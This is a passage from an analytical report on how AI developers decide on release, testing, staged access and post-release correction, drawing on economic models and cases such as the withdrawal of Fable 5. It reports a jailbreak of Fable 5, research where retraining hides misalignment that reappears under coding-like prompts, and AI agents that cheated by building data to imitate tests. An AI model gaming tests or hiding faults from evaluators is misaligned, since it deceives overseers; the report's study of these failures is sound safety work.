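The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and a safe release at C + v, where v is the value of a world without the system. It therefore maximises e^(−C/S)·(C + v). Its best choice is C = S − v if S is greater than v, and otherwise not to release the system.

Let v be 1. If S is also 1, the developer releases nothing and there is no risk. If S rises to 2, the developer chooses C = 1 and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 61 per cent. If S rises to 4, it chooses C = 3 and the chance drops to 47 per cent. Safety work makes a catastrophe more likely here because the developer attempts releases it would otherwise have thought too dangerous. If v is 0, meaning the developer considers going without the system no better than a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 37 per cent regardless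 of how much safety work is done.

These figures assume that the developer can always gain by making the system more capable. Suppose instead that the developer gains nothing beyond C = 3. Once S passes 4, it has no reason to make the system more capable, so more safety work reduces the risk. At S = 8, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 69 per cent. Air travel probably followed this pattern. Hardly anyone would board a plane as unreliable as the earliest ones, so making planes safer at first led to more crashes by getting people to fly. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight safer and did little to make pilots reckless.

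The main objection to applying this model to AI is that it assumes developers are holding back. If a company already releases the most capable system it can build, better safeguards can't lead it to release a more capable one. When people debated the model in 2024, critics thought developers were showing little such restraint. Defenders largely accepted this but expected restraint to matter more as systems became more valuable and more dangerous.

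The effect of a backstop on a single release depends on what the developer would have released without it. A company may be holding back a model or feature, or limiting who can use it, because of safety concerns. If a reliable rollback would lead the company to drop these restrictions, the backstop will add some risk as well as removing some. If the company would have made the same release anyway, only a cut in testing can offset the backstop's benefit.

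Critics also pointed out that much safety work measures danger without reducing it. An evaluation that reveals a serious fault doesn't make a capable system easier to release. It may also restrain the developer that most underestimates the risk, which would otherwise be the most likely to release. Measuring a backstop could restrain developers in the same way, for example if a drill showed that a rollback took two days when the release team had assumed two hours.

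### The climbing argument

A more radical argument is that delaying a failure can make it worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from eventually falling, so it would only make the fall worse.

Cappelen and his co-authors then apply the same reasoning to AI. They assume that a safety failure is certain, that a failure is expected to be worse the more powerful the system is, and that safety measures delay the first failure until systems are more powerful. It follows that if we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse, we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. They present this as a puzzle because the conclusion looks highly implausible but, they think, is hard to escape.

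Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that it has to be precise, while a powerful system can do great damage at random. They add that using AI to improve safety wouldn't settle the matter, because harm would only need to outpace safety briefly.

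Holists look beyond the first failure. They may hope to learn from it, expect the benefits of AI to outweigh it, or argue that postponing the first disaster can still save lives. Suppose a terrorist plans to bomb a village, then a town, then a city, and we can protect only the village. Protecting it makes the first attack larger but reduces the total death toll. Cappelen and colleagues reply that lessons may arrive too slowly and that the benefits are speculative. They concede that cases like the bombing, where later disasters are coming anyway, are complicated.

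The third reply, mitigation, is the closest to ship-then-patch. Its supporters accept that failures will happen and try to limit the damage, as a developer does by rolling back a release. Cappelen and colleagues object to ordinary mitigation only if it speeds up development of more powerful systems. They doubt that it could contain the worst failures, because repair takes more precision than destruction and nobody can undo a death. They also say that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because the climber could use them both to climb and to slow her fall.

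The argument depends largely on treating failure as certain. Suppose that a failure now would do 10 units of damage and a later one 100. A safety measure that might prevent failure altogether, but would otherwise delay it, is worth adopting only if its chance of preventing failure is above 90 per cent. If the later failure would do 15 units of damage, a chance of just over one in three is enough. The case against safety measures is therefore strong only if damage grows steeply with delay and the measures are unlikely to prevent failure permanently. The article gives general reasons to expect both, but no estimates.

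The argument also has little bearing on most product releases. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, which is far worse than the usual defect in a chatbot. Extending the argument to smaller failures would lead to the odd conclusion that developers should test weak systems less, so that these systems fail while they can do little damage. In the care model, a developer that pays for only part of the harm already tests too little.

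### The missing evidence from AI developers

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether AI developers, or the companies that deploy their models, test less when they trust a backstop. The claim that they do rests on economic models and comparisons with drivers. It is plausible, and a manager could reasonably plan for it, but nobody can yet estimate the size of the effect for AI. For instance, developers may have become willing to release more capable models after training on human feedback made those models more reliable, but this is a conjecture about their motives.

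A company that gave a rollback tool to some product teams before others could use its own records to compare how many hours each team spent on testing before and after getting it. The company would need to include releases that caused no trouble, because a review of incidents alone would have the same weakness as the police reports that Maheshri and Winston criticise. Asking engineers what they would do in an imaginary launch would be less informative, since they would have nothing at stake.

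Comparing how much developers test hosted and open-weight models is a less reliable way to estimate the effect of a backstop. A developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model after publishing its trained parameters, so it might test the model more before release. But people can also modify those copies and use them in ways that a hosted service would block, so a difference in testing might reflect these extra dangers rather than the missing backstop.

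Data on who was harmed would also help. Under Peltzman's explanation, safer cars would shift deaths from people inside cars to people outside them. The equivalent for AI would be a developer whose own losses from defects fell after it improved its patching, while complaints and injuries among users and bystanders rose. A fall in the developer's losses would not by itself show whether patching had reduced the harm or the harm had shifted to others.

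Until someone measures how much a backstop reduces testing, a company can avoid guessing by setting its test budget as if no patch were available. For the patch that mainly protects the developer, this means spending $6.44 million on tests instead of $3.22 million. Expected harm falls from $10 million to $2 million, and everyone together is $4.8 million better off. The developer itself is $1.6 million worse off, so a release team with a budget to protect is unlikely to do this voluntarily.

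## Choosing between release, limited release and delay

A developer can take care by testing more, releasing later, or releasing to a few people first. The last two make some people who would benefit from the system wait for it, a loss that the care model leaves out. If the system is very useful, avoiding that loss can justify an early release with known faults, even when everybody's gains and losses are counted.

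### Why a large market favours early release

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software firm that decides when to release a program and how much to invest in repairing it afterwards. An earlier release has more bugs. But a patch costs about the same to produce whether a thousand people install it or a million, because copies cost almost nothing. A larger market therefore lowers the cost of a patch per buyer, which favours releasing early and repairing later. A maker of physical goods has to repair each item separately, so in the model the size of its market has no effect on quality.

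Even so, Arora and colleagues found that a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This also comes from the size of the market. A monopolist's price keeps some people from buying, which leaves fewer buyers to spread the cost of a patch over.

In an invented example, getting a program a month early is worth 80 cents to each user, which is $1 for the extra month minus 20 cents for the trouble its bugs cause. Patching the extra bugs from early release costs $2 million. If all 4 million potential users had the program, the extra month would be worth $3.2 million to them, or $1.2 million after paying for the patch. A monopolist whose price leaves it with 2 million buyers can gain at most $1.6 million from the extra month, so it delays the release because the patch would cost more than that.

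The conclusion depends mainly on whether bugs hurt only buyers. Buyers who expect bugs pay less for the program, so the firm has a reason to care about the trouble bugs cause them. Suppose the early release also costs other people 50 cents for every user, perhaps because criminals take over users' computers and send spam from them. Releasing early to all 4 million users would then be worth $1.2 million, which is less than the patch costs, so it would be better to wait. But a monopolist with 3 million buyers would gain $0.4 million by releasing early, even though society as a whole would lose $1.1 million. A monopolist can therefore release too late when its bugs hurt only buyers and too early when they also hurt other people.

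The cost of patching an AI model is similar to that of patching other software, since one corrected version can serve every user. The assumption that buyers bear the harm fits AI much less well, because a model that helps someone commit fraud hurts people who never bought it.

### Software that runs on the vendor's servers

Most people use large AI models that run on the developer's servers. In *Patching the Cloud*, Choudhary and Zhang (2015) compared this arrangement with software that customers run themselves. They found that a vendor that hosts its software does best to release earlier, with more defects, and to patch a smaller proportion of them, even though it bears a larger share of the cost of defects. It also makes a larger profit, despite the extra costs. In the care model, by contrast, a developer that bore a larger share of the cost would test more.

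One possible explanation is that vendors were already paying for defects through lower prices. Hosting justifies less testing, for the same reason that faster repair does, if a vendor can deal with a defect more cheaply than thousands of customers separately can. *Patching the Cloud* finds that the hosting vendor may leave fewer defects after patching than is socially efficient.

Evidence from actual releases is thin. Of the 50 most popular games on the online store Steam in January 2016, 80 per cent had received urgent updates, such as hotfixes or patches outside the usual schedule. These games resemble hosted software in that Steam makes players install the latest version. But 36 per cent of the urgent updates changed a game's rules, which doesn't necessarily mean anything was broken. The figures also cover only announced updates and include no comparison with similar games that spent longer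 in testing, so they can't show whether easy patching led to earlier or buggier releases.

### What use reveals that tests miss

Developers also argue that use reveals faults no laboratory test would find. In a 2025 interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepted that the risks of AI are real but said that the only appropriate way to address them was to "ship product and learn". Experience with ordinary software gives this argument some support. In 2002 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said that error reports from users had helped the company eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP with one update.

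Some faults are too rare for a small team to find. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000. A thousand testers who hold ten conversations each have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, while 100,000 users who do the same would almost certainly see it. Users also try things that no tester thought of.

But the same calculation shows that a developer with 100 million users could find this fault by releasing to one in a thousand of them. It needs a full release only to find faults that are much rarer or that come from mass use, such as when millions of people act on the same bad advice on the same day.

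The argument also assumes that someone will recognise the fault and report it. That is likely if a program crashes, but less likely if a model gives plausible advice that turns out to be wrong months later. Early experience must also be typical of later experience. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, harm in the first period equals the long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero, so early use gives an accurate estimate on average. But a harm that builds up slowly, such as the loss of a skill, would look smaller at first than it really is. Finally, the harm done before the fault is fixed must be tolerable, which it may not be if it can't be undone.

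Whether to wait depends partly on how people learn about the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues describe two earlier models. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, which gives them a reason to delay. In Gans's model, they learn by using the technology, which can justify adopting it faster if they can reverse the decision. A developer that says it must release in order to learn should be able to name something it would learn from release that another month of testing would not reveal.

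### Testing with a small group first

Guerreiro and colleagues study a developer that can test its system on a small group before deciding whether to release it to everyone. A larger group is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. Each user imposes some harm on every household, but the developer bears at most one household's share. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic about the harm than the rest of society. For both reasons, the developer releases to everyone at once in many cases where someone who counted all the harm would test first.

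An invented example based on their equations has 100 households, and the system's price and its value to each user are both 10. Each user causes an expected total harm of 20, because the true figure is equally likely to be 2 or 38. A successful test would show which it is. A test with 50 testers is certain to succeed, while one with eight has a 40 per cent chance. The test period and the period after it count equally.

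| | Someone who counts all the harm | Developer that bears one household's share | Developer that bears 60 per cent of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm counted, per user | 20 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Households given access at first | 8 | 100 | 50 |
| Decision if the harm proves to be 38 | Withdraw | Keep selling | Withdraw |

The developer in the middle column skips the test because each sale earns it 10 and costs it 0.2. It also keeps selling when the harm turns out to be 38, since its own share is still less than 0.4. It would learn from releasing its system but have no reason to act on what it learned.

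In this model, a developer that does test uses too many people. The developer in the last column, which might face a partial tax on harm, loses only 2 on each tester, while everyone together loses 10. It therefore gives access to 50 households, causing a net loss of 500 for information worth only 400 on average, so never releasing the system would have been better. The careful choice of eight testers also has a drawback, because it will probably not reveal whether the system is good. Without that answer the system stays off the market, even though it is as likely as not to be good.

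Charging developers for all the harm they cause would solve the problem if they and the regulator agreed about the danger. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too readily. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) show that a regulator can do better by limiting the size of the test group and then approving the system or ordering its withdrawal. The regulator needs a good estimate of the harm to do this, but doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

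Some developers limit a release voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as the kind of limited release their model predicts. If a company would lose a lot from a public disaster, its incentives are closer to those in the last column of the table than the middle one.

### Racing a rival or waiting for it

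A developer without competitors can delay a release without losing customers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two rival firms, each of which can deploy its system in the first period or wait until the second. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one in the second period. A firm that waits can run tests, but these may be less reliable than deployment. A firm that deploys before its rival gets a larger share of the market.

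Choi and colleagues first consider the case where tests are perfect, so early deployment teaches the firms nothing. In an invented example with two firms, deploying in the first period loses a firm 1 on average, including the harm it has to pay for. The firms' systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, and there is an 80 per cent chance that both are. If they are safe, the later market is worth 10. Firms that deploy in the same period get 5 each, but if one deploys first, it gets 7 and its rival gets 3.

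If both firms wait, each expects 0.8 × 5 = 4. If only one deploys early, it expects 0.8 × 7 − 1 = 4.6 and its rival expects 2.4. The rival can expect 3 by deploying early too, so both deploy early and each expects 3 instead of 4.

Firms with similar systems have more reason to race, because a head start matters only if both systems are safe, and that is more likely when the systems are similar. If the risks in the example were independent, both systems would be safe only 64 per cent of the time, and the expected benefit of a head start would fall from 1.6 to 1.28. Choi and colleagues think this matters for AI because most leading language systems build on a few similar models and may share their faults.

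Competition can also slow firms down. If tests are unreliable and the systems are alike, each firm can learn about its own system by watching what happens to its rival's users. Each would then rather let the other go first, so only one may deploy early, or neither, even when they would jointly earn more if both did. As the danger rises, the firms in the model go from racing to waiting for each other. At a high enough level of danger, neither would deploy early even if they could coordinate.

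The benchmark in these comparisons is the firms' joint profit, but the public may benefit from a delay that costs the firms money. Choi and colleagues find that if an unsafe system would do great harm to society, the best outcome is for neither firm to deploy early, unless payoffs in the second period count for sufficiently more than those in the first.

In the working paper that preceded *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) found that competition also leads the firm whose product offers customers more value to release it earlier, and with more bugs, than a monopolist would. Its customers can still be better off, because they get the product sooner and more support afterwards.

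*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. The 338 participants played in pairs and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a participant forward one step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Participants who won or tied could suffer a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

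The results supported neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the rival had just made one.

Participants who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of race position was significant in only one of the two most complete statistical models (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 in the other). The participants also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show what people do when someone else will bear the loss. Still, the experiment gives someone judging a release a reason to ask whether the team moved its launch date after a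 rival's announcement.

### Giving defenders access first

A limited release can reveal a model's own faults, and it can also give defenders time to fix flaws in other software. Some AI models can find these security flaws, which helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, modelled a developer that can give such a model to defenders some weeks before attackers get it.

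The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from a shipped patch. Landolt and colleagues give each step a weekly chance of success. If both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, their figures imply that an attacker who finds the flaw independently needs about 7 weeks on average, while the defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. An attacker with only the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 needs about 12 weeks, so on average the defender ships first.

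When attackers and defenders both moved from GPT-4o to Mythos, the modelled frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. Giving defenders Mythos 24 weeks before attackers got it brought the frequency back down to 0.27.

The weekly chances of success behind these figures are estimates, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues got them by having the language model GPT-5.1 play five security experts, using benchmark results and the models' documentation. When they varied the estimates, giving defenders early access remained the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of trials, depending on which models they compared. The best length for the head start is much less certain. For Mythos it was 24 weeks with two flaws to repair but 12 with only one, and it also depends on an assumed cost of delay.

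The basic idea has some practical support. Mozilla reportedly used its early access to Mythos to find and fix 271 security flaws in Firefox before any public release. But the model assumes that attackers stay one generation behind for the whole window. A leak, or a comparable AI system from another developer, would shorten the defenders' head start.

Defenders also need a reason to use the time. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank that repairs its software while an attacker looks for flaws. Liability for harm makes the bank work harder, but an attacker who expects repairs also hurries. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents, so it may be best to make the bank liable for only part of the harm. Full liability is better if the bank has access for long enough before the attacker does, because the bank can do more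 in that time.

In Gans's model, the best policy may be to withhold the AI model, stage its release or release it immediately, depending on the costs and benefits. Greater benefits from wide access can justify both a shorter window of staged access and weaker liability. If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, staged access is best in more cases, but the window doesn't have to be longer.

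## Checking that a deployed model can be corrected

A developer that plans to repair a model after release has often never tried the repair. Before it cuts any tests because it expects to repair the model later, it needs to know how long the repair would take and whether it would last.

### Six ways to correct a model

The table lists the main ways to correct a model that runs on the developer's own servers, roughly in order of speed and depth. The times are rough estimates, counted from the decision to act.

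| Correction | What it changes | Time needed | What it can break | Who usually has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The text the developer places ahead of each conversation | Minutes to hours | Behaviour in unrelated conversations | The product team |
| Filters | Which requests and answers get through | Hours to adjust a filter, days or weeks to train one | Harmless requests that look like harmful ones | The product and safety teams |
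| Restricted features or users | Who can use the model, how much and with which tools | Minutes to hours | Applications that need the feature | The product and legal teams |
| Rollback | Which version of the model answers | Hours to days | Improvements in the newer version, and applications built on it | Senior management |
| Further training | The model's parameters | Days to weeks, with testing | Abilities unrelated to the fault | The research, safety and release teams |
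| Withdrawal | Whether anyone can use the model | Minutes to hours | Every application without a substitute | Senior management, unless a government orders it |

New instructions and filters leave the model itself unchanged, so the fault is still there if they fail. Business customers often write their own instructions, so a correction to the developer's chat app may not reach them.

Stricter filters miss less harm but refuse more harmless requests. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. A user who found a small gap in the filter would then be more likely to reach something harmless than something dangerous.

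*Deployment Corrections* lists narrower restrictions, including blocking particular users, limiting access to approved users, capping the number of prompts and removing tools such as web browsing. Many of these work only if the developer can tell its users apart.

A rollback, which OpenAI used for GPT-4o in April 2025, requires an older version that is still ready to run and doesn't have the same fault. If the developer isn't sure whether earlier versions have the fault, it may have to withdraw them as well.

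Further training changes a model more deeply than other corrections do, but it may still not remove the problem. *Deployment Corrections* points out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability behind them.

### Preparing the correction in advance

Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote *Deployment Corrections* in 2023, when there was little public work on what to do about a dangerous model after release. They borrowed a four-stage process from cybersecurity:

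1. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds for a correction and decides who can order one.
2. In monitoring, it keeps testing the released model and looks for trouble in usage data, user reports and the news.
3. In execution, it contains the incident and then repairs the cause.
4. In recovery, it decides whether to restore the model, informs customers and investigates what happened.

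One example of a proposed threshold is evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model available only to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation. If the design had already spread, the restriction would be too late to contain that incident, but it could still prevent the next one.

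O'Brien and his co-authors leave open who should have the authority to order a correction. They suggest automatic triggers where people would be too slow, and manual ones for problems nobody foresaw. They also mention Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop work. Toyota's rule is the opposite of the one in Li's model, where either party alone could keep a poor project going. A company that adopted Toyota's rule would make its threat to withdraw a model more credible, but it would also have some unnecessary stops.

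Customers also need to prepare for corrections. A hospital that uses a model might need an older model, other software or human staff to take over, and its contract should allow the developer to correct the model.

A follow-up report, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), treats these corrections as one of several layers of safeguards and calls for continuous logging to support them. Anthropic has since adopted some similar measures. If a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch the main channels around the clock for reports of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards).

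Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would consider how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class. O'Brien and his co-authors recommended thresholds and procedures of this kind, but Anthropic acknowledged that the industry still had no agreed standard for severity.

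### How harm grows before the correction arrives

The time to correction has four parts: detection, until someone notices the fault; diagnosis, until the team understands it; decision, until someone with authority chooses a correction; and rollout, until that correction reaches users.

Suppose a fault initially causes 100 harmful answers a day. The table compares a steady rate with one that doubles every four days, perhaps because users are sharing a jailbreak.

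| Stage | Length | Harmful answers, steady rate | Harmful answers, doubling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 days | 400 | 577 |
| Diagnosis | 2 days | 200 | 478 |
| Decision | 1 day | 100 | 309 |
| Rollout | 1 day | 100 | 367 |
| Total | 8 days | 800 | 1,731 |

The total number of harmful answers depends only on the combined length of the four stages. Saving a day at any stage, whether by meeting sooner or by speeding up the engineering, therefore prevents 100 harmful answers at the steady rate and 367 at the doubling rate. A one-hour rollback shortens only the last stage and does not reduce delays in the first three.

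Containment can help more than a faster repair. If the team restricts the faulty feature as soon as it detects the problem, and this stops 90 per cent of the harm from then on, the totals fall to 440 and about 690. If it instead halves the time taken for diagnosis, decision and rollout, they fall only to 600 and about 1,055.

All this assumes the repair works. Suppose each repair has a one in four chance of failing completely, and after each failure the team needs another eight days to notice and try again. At the steady rate, expected harm rises from 800 to about 1,067. It would rise further if the first repair made the fault harder to detect.

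### Whether further training removes a fault or hides it

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied that possibility in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. Earlier research had shown that this narrow training can cause bad behaviour elsewhere, such as dangerous medical advice. They then tried to repair the model by training it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. To test it, they asked eight open questions, collected 100 answers to each, and repeated the whole procedure with three separately trained copies.

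After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no bad answers to the ordinary questions and did about as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. But when the prompt resembled the earlier coding tasks, 0.41 per cent of its answers were still bad, all of them to two of the eight questions. The original model gave no bad answers with the same prompt.

The gap was much wider when Dubiński and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in a single round of training. When 20 per cent of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time under ordinary testing, but 22.3 per cent of the time when the prompt resembled the coding tasks. This experiment is about preventing a fault, so it is weaker evidence about repair after release, but it does show that an ordinary test may reveal little of the fault.

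Further training still helped a lot, reducing bad answers even when the prompt resembled the coding tasks. Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up small-scale and artificial, and they think developers who know the limits of such training may find it worth using. But a developer that tested only with ordinary questions would have concluded that the repair was complete.

Changing a model's instructions can cause a similar problem. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 had learned to write insecure code under an instruction that called for malicious behaviour. Harmless instructions, such as a request to be direct and honest, later led it to give bad answers, though they had no such effect on the original model. A developer that corrects a fault with new instructions should therefore repeat its safety tests with those instructions in place.

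More encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents devised training methods for ten known faults, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could spend up to 48 hours improving their methods against three to five tests for each fault.

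For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a test the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further checks reduced the fault in almost all simulated conversations of up to five turns and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents improved their methods against a single test, the gains did not carry over.

Dubiński and colleagues used general examples of good behaviour to try to repair a fault they had created themselves. Chen and colleagues instead targeted specific faults and measured each in several ways, using faults that already had public tests. A developer who discovers a new fault may have to build tests for it first, which lengthens diagnosis.

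Chen and colleagues also checked for side effects, rejecting any method that clearly lowered scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. That rule would miss a small loss, or damage to an ability outside those three areas. Most experiments used small models with about two to seven billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

Monitoring also caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of the agents' 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Some agents had built training data to imitate the test. A human repair team with a deadline could be tempted to do the same, so someone outside the team should choose the final test.

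### Whether removed knowledge returns

A developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without training a new one from scratch. Researchers call this unlearning. Several studies have found that the knowledge can return when someone later trains the model on harmless material.

*BLUR* (2025), a set of tests for unlearning, reports a biosecurity example in which models that had unlearned the content of certain medical articles regained some of it after training on general-purpose data. The effect was stronger when the new data overlapped more with the deleted material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also found that models tended to recover deleted content after training on harmless data.

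One explanation is that unlearning can suppress knowledge without erasing it. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that come to block an answer while the knowledge behind it remains. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that later, unrelated training almost entirely reversed the changes made to erase a piece of knowledge.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that the later training in these tests may teach a model the deleted material again, which would make successful unlearning look like a failure. It also finds that results vary with the format of the training data.

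Other tests may make unlearning look too easy. Many use invented facts that researchers have recently added to a model. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studied models that handle images as well as text, found that such facts disappear much faster than knowledge from the original training. Success in removing invented facts is therefore weak evidence that a developer could remove what a commercial model learned in its original training.

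Nobody knows yet how often deleted knowledge returns in commercial use. But developers keep updating their models, and some let customers train their own versions, so testing only on the day of the repair is not enough. The developer should repeat the test after each update and on a sample of customers' versions. Where it can't, it can use filters or tighter access, since neither depends on the knowledge having been deleted.

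### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

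The restriction applied to only some users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic said that weaker models could do the same, a conclusion it had an obvious interest in reaching. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* also relayed press reports that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

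Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic could not restore access on its own. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after the company accepted several security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

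During those 18 days Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It is unclear how much of that time Anthropic spent on the repair and how much on reaching an agreement with the government.

When Fable 5 was withdrawn, running sessions ended with an error and software that sent requests to the model stopped working, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. New sessions went to Opus 4.8 or the user's default model, and Anthropic told companies that had built on Fable 5 to switch. Subscribers also lost about ten days of using the model at no extra cost. Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch* reported that customers who had upgraded after 9 June could get a partial refund if they cancelled before 20 June.

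One cost outlasted the withdrawal, since the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Withdrawing an established model would probably be far harder on users than withdrawing Fable 5, which had been available for only three days and whose predecessor was still running. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. *Deployment Corrections* notes that neither had been built into many other products by then.

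The case is also weak evidence about whether a developer would withdraw a model voluntarily, because Anthropic was complying with an order it disagreed with. It does show that a state can impose a hard constraint on a release, at least for a few weeks.

### Keeping a record of safety debt

Software engineers use the term "technical debt" for the future cost of shortcuts they take now. *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (2026) extends the idea to AI, defining safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps between a system's current safety approach and the one it needs. Safety debt is harder to manage than technical debt because a system's capabilities and uses change unpredictably, and closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem. Attackers, or AI systems themselves, may also exploit the gaps, and the harm falls largely on third parties.

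The last of these differences makes safety debt similar to a soft budget constraint, whereas technical debt usually makes the company's own engineering slower and more expensive.

A release team could apply the idea by listing every area it has not tested, such as very long conversations or medical questions in a particular language. For each area, it would record the cost of the test, who might be harmed, the correction available and a date for the test. Suppose an untested area has a 1 per cent chance each month of causing $5 million of harm. Leaving it untested has an expected cost of $50,000 a month, whoever pays, so a $200,000 test that would prevent the harm recovers its cost in four months. The team could sensibly launch first if it will run the test within weeks, but not if it keeps postponing it.

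Each entry also needs an owner, because a developer and the companies building on its model may each leave a test to the other. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), a co-author of Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari describes how the three modelled this problem. They found that if a weak safety rule applies only to the company building the application, the developer may cut its own safety work by more than that company adds.

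The owner should close an entry only after doing the test, and not because nobody has complained.

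## Identifying harms and releases that no later fix can reach

Even a correction that a developer has planned and rehearsed can do no good. Sometimes nobody can undo the harm, as with a death, a leaked secret or an action an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) has already taken on someone else's computers. In other cases the developer can't reach the system because other people hold copies of it.

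A release can have either problem without the other. If a hosted chatbot gives advice that kills someone, the developer can change the chatbot within hours, which may prevent more deaths but can't undo the first. If a published model makes mistakes in invoices, customers can get their money back, but the developer can't make anyone install a corrected version. A published model that helps someone build a weapon has both problems.

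### Sorting failures before a release

A fix also has to arrive in time, and whether it does depends on how soon someone notices the fault and how fast it does harm. The table sorts eight failures that a release team might expect, based on rough judgements about typical cases.

| Expected failure | Will anyone notice? | How fast is the harm? | Can anyone undo it? | Can the developer reach the system? |
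|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot misstates the refund policy | Yes, customers complain | Days | Yes, with money | Yes |
| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice | Often not, or too late | Hours to weeks | Not if someone dies | Yes |
| A model reveals one customer's data to another | Sometimes | Seconds | No | Yes |
| An agent deletes files on another company's system | Yes, if something stops working | Minutes | Only if the owner has backups | It can stop the agent but can't repair the files |
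| Users gradually lose a skill they no longer practise | Hardly | Months or years | Partly, with retraining | Yes |
| A customer's own copy contains a known fault | Depends on the customer | Varies | Varies | Only if the customer installs the fix |
| People strip the safeguards from an open-weight model | Rarely | Days | Depends on what they do with it | No |
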